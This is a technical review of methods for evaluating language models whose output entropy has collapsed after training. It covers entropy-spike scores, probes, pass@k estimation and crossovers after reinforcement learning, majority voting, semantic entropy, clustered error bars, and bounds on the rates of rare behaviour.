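Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, look at how token entropy changes while a model writes. In mathematics, they found 1.7 to 3.6 times as many sudden rises in wrong responses as in correct ones. Their score uses two counts. One is the number of positions where entropy rises by more than a set amount over the next few tokens. The other is the number of positions where entropy is well above its lowest earlier value. With Hₜ for the entropy at token t,

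EDIS = ½ (S_burst + S_rebound) · (1 + Var(H))

A low score indicates a steady response. For example, the entropies (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) both average 0.2. If both thresholds are 0.5 and the method compares neighbouring tokens, the steady sequence scores 0 and the one with a spike scores 1.16.

Zhu and colleagues used the score to weight votes among 16 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on four math benchmarks averaged 60.6%, compared with 50.9% when they weighted by average entropy. The difference between correct and wrong responses persisted at several stages of training and different sampling temperatures.

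Entropy collapse could still make the score useless, because the thresholds are fixed amounts. If training reduces every entropy in the example to a tenth of its value, the spike is only 0.1 and both sequences score 0. An evaluator would have to lower the thresholds and check that they still work. The counts also tend to grow with the number of tokens, so the score may partly measure length. EDIS isn't a probability, so it needs something like Platt scaling before anyone can use it as a confidence. The experiments covered only mathematics, so they provide no evidence about other subjects.

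### Probes and classifiers

A probe is a small model that uses the language model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right. It doesn't use the output probabilities, so it can work even if they are all close to 1. But it needs answers labelled right or wrong for training, and it may learn patterns that hold only for one kind of question.

Damani and colleagues' results suggest that poor transfer to other datasets is a serious problem. Their linear probe on the final layer had an ECE of 0.10 on HotPotQA but 0.38 on other datasets, and it ranked answers only slightly better than chance on both. A probe for a model trained on mathematics ranked answers better on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.65, but dropped to 0.53 elsewhere. The classifier, a second language model that reads the question and the full solution, reached 0.78 on mathematics but only 0.55 on other subjects.

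Kadavath and colleagues got a similar result when they trained an added output to predict whether a model would know the answer to a question. After training on trivia, its predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but on other tasks they were often poorly calibrated and usually underconfident.

Collapsed probabilities can rank answers better than a probe does. On HotPotQA, the average probability of the answer tokens had the highest AUROC in the table, 0.72, although its ECE was 0.36. Platt scaling could have corrected much of that error without changing how it ranked the answers. For the model trained on mathematics, the same measure had an AUROC of only 0.52. A sensible first step is to check AUROC on a sample of labelled questions to see whether rescaling is enough or the evaluator needs another signal.

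## Repeated sampling when the samples agree

Evaluators can avoid token probabilities by collecting many complete responses to each question. The responses can show whether a model is able to solve a problem at all, how confident it is in an answer, and how often it does something rare. But if every response is the same, those after the first add almost no information.

### Estimating pass@k

The formula 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ requires the true success rate s, which nobody knows. Replacing s with the observed share of correct responses gives a result that is too low on average, because (1 − s)ᵏ is a convex function of s. Mark Chen and colleagues introduced an unbiased estimator in 2021 for models that write code. The evaluator draws n responses, with n at least as large as k, and counts the correct ones, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k responses that contain at least one correct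 response:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 3 of 10 responses are correct and k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible groups contain no correct response, so the estimate is 0.92. Putting 0.3 into the simple formula gives 0.83. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions.

The ranking of two models by pass@k can reverse as k grows. For example, model A might solve each of two questions 30% of the time, while model B always solves one and never solves the other.

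| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Model B is better with one attempt, but more attempts only repeat the same success and the same failure, so Model A overtakes it at k = 2. In general, for a given average success rate, pass@k is lower when success rates differ more between questions. Reinforcement learning that moves some questions towards 100% and others towards zero can therefore raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k.

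### Base models that overtake at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports such reversals in mathematics, programming and questions about images. It compares models before and after RLVR, using up to 1,024 responses per problem. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128.

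They also followed one GRPO run on competition mathematics. The table shows the results on 2,000 training problems and 821 test problems.

| Training steps | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

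The reversal was less general than the paper's summary implies. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, pass@256 stayed within about two percentage points of the base model's on both problem sets. Reinforce++ scored slightly higher than the base model on both sets and on a third benchmark.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already write, without adding new ones. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. They also found that the base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, but checked this on only two problems.

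Low entropy only partly explained the gap in pass@k. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's at a temperature of 0.6. On one benchmark, this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. As with temperature scaling, flattening the distribution didn't undo the changes training had made to the relative probabilities of the alternatives.

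### Lucky guesses

At large k, a model can get credit for a correct answer that it reached by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would find the right answer to about 64% of the problems. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that this makes pass@k misleading when the answers come from a limited set. It proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems for which at least a fraction τ of the responses are correct. In the example above, model A has a Cover@0.2 of 1 and a Cover@0.5 of 0, while model B scores 0.5 on both. Raising τ quickly removes the credit for random guessing, but it also removes the credit for any method that the model rarely finds.

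Another approach is to check the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a response only if its final answer is right and a second language model judges its chain of thought correct. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with reinforcement learning. The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k and sometimes overtook it. The check rejected many of the base model's solutions for flawed reasoning, while the trained model's solutions usually passed. On Minerva, however, the trained model showed no improvement over the base model even with the check.

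Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and manually checked the reasoning for the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain all of the base model's successes, but six AIME problems are too few to show how many they do explain.

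*Steepest Paths First* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made little difference to ordinary pass@256 on harder mathematics problems. With thinking mode on and counting only responses of up to 8,192 tokens, pass@256 was 90.4% before training and 90.8% after. Pass@1 rose from 53.5% to 64.6%. The researchers also used judge models to check 192 responses to each of 50 hard problems for valid reasoning. According to one judge, reinforcement learning raised the number of problems with a valid solution from 5 to 26 with thinking mode off, but only from 25 to 30 with it on. Turning thinking mode on, without any training, would therefore have produced most of the apparent gain seen with it off.

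### Longer training and teacher guidance

The ProRL paper argues that prolonged training on varied tasks enables a model to solve problems that its base model cannot. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested the released model on 1,060 competition problems, after removing duplicates and problems from another model's training set. With 128 responses per problem, ProRL's pass@1 was 11.4 percentage points higher than its starting model's, but its pass@128 was 2.1 points lower. Prolonged training did not prevent the reversal on these problems, though this doesn't rule out gains on other kinds of task.

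The reversal doesn't always happen either. On the same problems, AceReason-7B was still 0.8 points ahead of its starting model at k = 128, and Skywork-OR1-7B was almost level with its own. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 for three families of base model. Its method uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. The teacher supplies reasoning that the base model may lack, so the result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who found that learning from a stronger model can raise pass@k at every k.

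### Token limits and statistical noise

Most pass@k graphs can't establish that two curves really cross. The estimates at neighbouring values of k use the same responses, so a chance fluctuation affects a whole stretch of the curve. Yang therefore calculates a confidence band for the difference between two models' pass@k that covers all values of k at once. The band confirms a reversal only if it lies above zero at some smaller k and below zero at some larger one.

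Only one of nine released models met this test at token limits between about 3,000 and 16,000, and it no longer did after correcting for testing several models. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. The curves crossed visibly for all four, but three of the crossings could have been due to chance. The tests had little power, so these results don't rule out a reversal. Yang estimates that a test with 1,000 problems and 256 responses to each would detect a loss as small as ProRL's only 21% of the time.

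The limit on response length also matters, because an unfinished response counts as wrong. The table compares DeepScaleR-1.5B with its starting model on the same 1,000 problems. The last two columns show the trained model's lead in percentage points, with the largest k in brackets.

| Token limit | Unfinished, starting model | Unfinished, trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
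| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 | 0.5 (64) |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 | −1.1 (256) |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 | −1.5 (64) |

The reversal is absent at the shortest limit, uncertain at the middle one and statistically confirmed at the longest. At k = 1, the trained model's lead under the shortest limit shrank by more than half when the limit was long enough for the starting model to finish.

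Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four versions of GRPO and tested each on 3,000 new problems with k up to 4,096. All four fell behind the base model near k = 200 and ended 10 to 17 problems behind, although the confidence band confirmed the reversal for only one. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning ended 24 problems ahead, but it had learned from reference solutions that the GRPO models never saw, so the models differed in training data as well as training objective.

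### Problems that training makes unsolvable

Reinforcement learning can have opposite effects on problems that were equally hard for the starting model. The starting model for ProRL solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

Yang attributes the reversals to a small group of such failures. The starting model solved 33 of the 1,060 competition problems at least once that ProRL never solved. Without these 33, the reversal disappears. At k = 128 this is true by definition, because the difference between the models is the number of newly solved problems minus the number of lost ones. Some of the 33 may also be due to chance, since a model with a success rate of 1 in 128 on a problem fails all 128 attempts 37% of the time.

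Further sampling gives better evidence. In an earlier test of ProRL with a limit of 16,000 tokens, 22 problems had become unsolvable. Yang collected 4,352 responses to each, and 13 still had no correct answer. Nearly all the responses were complete, and 88% of them gave the most common wrong answer to their problem. On nine problems, Yang gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution that the starting model had written. Even with 4,096 tokens of that solution, ProRL reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

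These problems fit Fan and colleagues' explanation that training on small groups of responses suppresses correct methods that don't appear in the group. They also fit the finding in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* that answers to hard questions often converge on a mistake.

### How entropy relates to average accuracy and pass@64

In the runs by Jin and colleagues, the entropy in the training logs did not reliably predict average accuracy. The table lists the rank correlations for average accuracy beside those for pass@64.

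| Benchmark | Average accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva Math | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Higher entropy was associated with higher pass@64 on all five mathematics benchmarks, as expected if varied responses help, but only weakly on the two AIME benchmarks. The association was slightly negative on programming and instruction-following. Measuring entropy therefore cannot replace measuring pass@k on the task of interest.

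Averages over benchmarks can also mislead. Plain GRPO with four updates per batch raised average pass@64 on the five mathematics benchmarks from 68.4% to 71.3%, although pass@64 fell on MATH500, AMC and Minerva. The whole gain came from the AIME exams, mainly because the model solved seven more problems on the 2025 exam. On programming and instruction-following combined, every training method that Jin and colleagues tried lowered average pass@64 relative to the base model.

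### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both models should answer the same questions, none of which appeared in training, with the same grader and a token limit that lets nearly all responses finish. The evaluator should draw at least as many responses to each question as the largest k and report the share left unfinished. Because both models answer the same questions, the evaluator should compare their results in pairs, question by question. If a model has a thinking mode, a comparison with that mode off may mostly measure how well the model performs without it.

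Using the same temperature for both models may be unfair. A low temperature usually helps when a model gets only one attempt, while a higher one can help when it gets 256 and only one has to be correct. If B is correct in the running example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the trained model's pass@10 from 1% to 25%, still well below the base model's 80% at temperature 1. Yue and colleagues used 0.6 for both models because the base model produced more incoherent text above 1, but in their own test the trained model did slightly better at large k with a higher temperature. A fairer comparison would use a separate set of questions to choose the best temperature for each model and each k.

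Truncated sampling can exaggerate the difference. Yang used a top-p setting of 0.95, as did Yue and colleagues. This setting limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. In the running example, the trained model gives A more than 95% probability, so B can never appear and pass@k is zero at every k. At temperature 1, the same setting removes only D from the base model's options. Truncation doesn't explain all of the failures Yang found, since 2,048 of the 4,352 responses to each of the 13 unsolved problems used no top-p limit.

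### Majority voting

A system usually has to return one answer without knowing which of its responses is right. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common answer. It helps when the correct answer is the most common one and the errors are scattered. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the vote settles on the model's most likely answer as the number of responses grows. The vote's accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct.

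A model with 1 billion parameters generated 256 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one response was correct for 88% of the problems, but voting chose the correct answer for only 45% and hardly improved after about 64 responses.

Entropy collapse doesn't lower this limit if the most likely answer stays the same. In the running example, a large enough vote returns A for both the base and the trained model. The trained model already gives A with one response, so voting doesn't change the result.

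When a model's most likely answer is wrong, adding more votes lowers accuracy. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong one 50% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost never be right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of 198 difficult science questions for two small models. Their overall accuracy didn't necessarily fall, because the gains on the remaining questions can be larger than the losses.

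### Agreement as a sign of confidence

The share of responses that agree can also serve as a measure of confidence, as in the discussion of calibration. Semantic entropy refines this measure. Farquhar and colleagues popularized it in 2024 as a way to detect false statements by language models. In the usual procedure, which *HalluScan* (2026) describes, the evaluator samples several responses and groups two together if a classifier finds that each entails the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution of responses across these groups.

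Ten responses that divide by meaning into groups of seven, two and one have a semantic entropy of 0.80 nats. Ten with the same meaning have an entropy of zero, whether that meaning is true or false. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which five samples repeat one wrong answer, so the answer counts as reliable under semantic entropy.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a test of this weakness by Tan and colleagues. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting errors where the samples disagreed and 0.46 where all 15 samples gave the same wrong answer. The second result is almost inevitable, because if every error has zero entropy, no correct answer can have lower entropy, and the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. How much this matters in practice depends on how many of a model's errors are of this kind.

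Althoubi investigated this with Qwen3 models, whose thinking mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. For a question with n wrong responses, of which nₐ give the wrong answer a, the chance that two of them agree is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If four of six wrong responses give 12 as the answer and two give 15, C is 0.47. Thinking raised the average C in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes on five benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on the difficult science questions. Thinking also raised the average C in all nine comparisons restricted to questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

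This comparison isolates the effect of writing out reasoning, but not that of reinforcement learning, because both modes use the same trained weights. Yang's controlled runs provide more direct evidence of the effect of reinforcement learning. GRPO reduced the average number of distinct answers per problem from 18.2 to between 4.0 and 4.4, and raised the share of the most common answer from 51% to at least 83%. After supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 8.6 and 69%. Some of this narrowing is beneficial, because the trained models were also right more often.

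Agreement was still a useful signal in Althoubi's tests. With eight responses per question, its AUROC for the smaller model on MATH-500 was 0.92 with thinking and 0.95 without. On the other four benchmarks combined, it was 0.81 with thinking and 0.87 without. Thinking concentrated the errors but also made them rarer, and voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors in models with and without reasoning. Weighting the votes by other measures of confidence was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset.

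Agents that perform multi-step tasks show a similar pattern. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because an early mistake often led to the same wrong result. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but only 54% to 62% of the questions were then answered. On 5.5% to 10% of tasks, all the runs agreed on a wrong answer, and no agreement threshold can remove those errors.

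### Error bars with repeated responses

Repeated responses to one question are not as informative about a model's general accuracy as responses to different questions. Bay and Yearick borrow a correction from survey research, where members of one household tend to resemble each other. If there are n responses per question, their effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two responses to the same question. For independent sampling, it equals the variance of the success rates across questions divided by s̄(1 − s̄), where s̄ is the average success rate. Model A in the earlier example has a ρ of 0, because both questions are equally hard for it, and model B has a ρ of 1. However large n becomes, n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ. With m questions, the standard error of the average accuracy is

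SE = √(s̄(1 − s̄) / (m · n_eff))

The table shows the standard error in percentage points for 100 questions and an accuracy of 60%.

| ρ | 1 response each | 10 responses each | 100 responses each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Bay and Yearick estimated ρ, the correlation in correctness between responses to the same problem, at 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama models on two mathematics benchmarks. At those values, 10,000 responses per problem give about as much information as two independent responses. If training pushes success rates on individual problems towards 0% or 100%, ρ rises towards 1, and all the responses to a problem together give about as much information as one.

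Treating repeated samples as independent when they agree can make error bars far too small. Suppose a collapsed model answers 30 questions 64 times each, gives the same response to a question every time, and gets 60% of the questions right. Treating the 1,920 responses as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points. The correct figure is 8.9 points, because there are only 30 questions. Resampling whole questions, along with all their responses, avoids the mistake.

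These error bars describe how well the result generalises to similar questions. If the evaluator cares only about the particular questions in the benchmark, repeated responses reduce the remaining error, and a stable model needs fewer of them. Estimating a success rate of 50% on one question to within a standard error of 0.1 takes 25 responses, but a rate of 98% takes only two. A few repeats on a sample of questions can show whether the model is that stable, and the evaluator can then use the remaining responses on new questions.

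Using more problems, with fewer responses to each, can make a loss much easier to detect. Yang calculated the chance of detecting DeepScaleR's loss at large k with about a million responses, split equally between the trained model and its starting model. The chance was 88% with 4,000 problems and 128 responses per problem from each model, but 49% with 1,000 problems and 512 responses per problem from each model.

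### Rare behaviour

Evaluators also sample repeatedly to look for rare behaviour, such as an agent deleting files that it should keep. If the behaviour has a probability of r and n independent responses don't show it, the largest r still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Since −ln 0.05 is about 3, the solution is about 3/n for large n. A thousand responses without the behaviour put its rate below about 0.3%, and establishing a rate below one in a million takes about three million such responses. The bound still holds when all the responses are identical, but it applies only to that prompt and those sampling settings.

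This restriction matters more for a near-deterministic model, because its behaviour may vary mainly between prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts always trigger the behaviour and the rest never do. Sampling a thousand responses to one randomly chosen prompt will miss the behaviour 99% of the time, while sampling one response to each of a thousand different prompts will almost certainly find it. If those prompts are a random sample of real use and none triggers the behaviour, the 3/n bound applies to the average rate in real use. Paraphrases of a single prompt are less informative, since they may all trigger the behaviour or all fail to.

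A higher temperature makes rare responses easier to find but changes their frequency. Option D in the trained model has a probability of 0.001 at temperature 1 and 0.029 at temperature 2. Importance sampling corrects for this. The evaluator draws responses from a more varied distribution q and weights each by p(y)/q(y), where p is the distribution of interest:

r̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ (p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)) · 1[yᵢ shows the behaviour]

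The last factor is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. A thousand draws at temperature 2 contain about 29 Ds, each with a weight of 0.035. The estimate is again 0.001 on average, with a standard error of about 18% of that value. A thousand draws at temperature 1 contain one D on average, and the standard error is as large as the rate.

Importance sampling works much less well for long responses, because the weights of all the tokens multiply. If the logarithm of each token's weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the logarithm of a 1,000-token response's weight has a standard deviation of 3.2. If that logarithm is normally distributed, 22,000 weighted responses give an estimate about as precise as one unweighted response would. Software noise adds to the problem unless the same program computes both probabilities. The method is therefore most practical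 when the behaviour depends on a short answer or a single decision.

For a short, fixed response, the evaluator can calculate the probability from the model's log-probabilities without waiting for the response to appear in a sample. This can distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, whereas at either rate a set of 256 samples would contain no example at least 77% of the time. If the behaviour can take many forms, adding up the probabilities of the known ones gives only a lower limit on its total probability.

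Reading the log-probability after a chain of thought can miss most of the risk. Suppose 0.5% of a model's chains of thought lead almost certainly to D, and D has a probability of 0.1% after the rest. The overall probability of D is about 0.6%. But there is a 61% chance that a hundred rollouts include none of the dangerous chains, in which case averaging the probability of D over them gives only 0.1%.

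An evaluator might also compute the log-probability of an unwanted response for a thousand prompts, fit a curve to the highest values, and estimate the worst case among a million prompts. This estimate assumes that the curve continues in the same way beyond the data. Yang's attempt to extrapolate pass@k illustrates the risk, although it used counts of correct responses, not log-probabilities. Statistical models fitted to 256 responses per problem predicted reasonably well where the base model would overtake. At k = 4,096, however, the fitted model predicted that one GRPO version would be 1.2 percentage points ahead of the base model and the supervised model 0.3 points behind it. Direct sampling showed the GRPO version 0.3 points behind the base model and the supervised model 0.8 points ahead.
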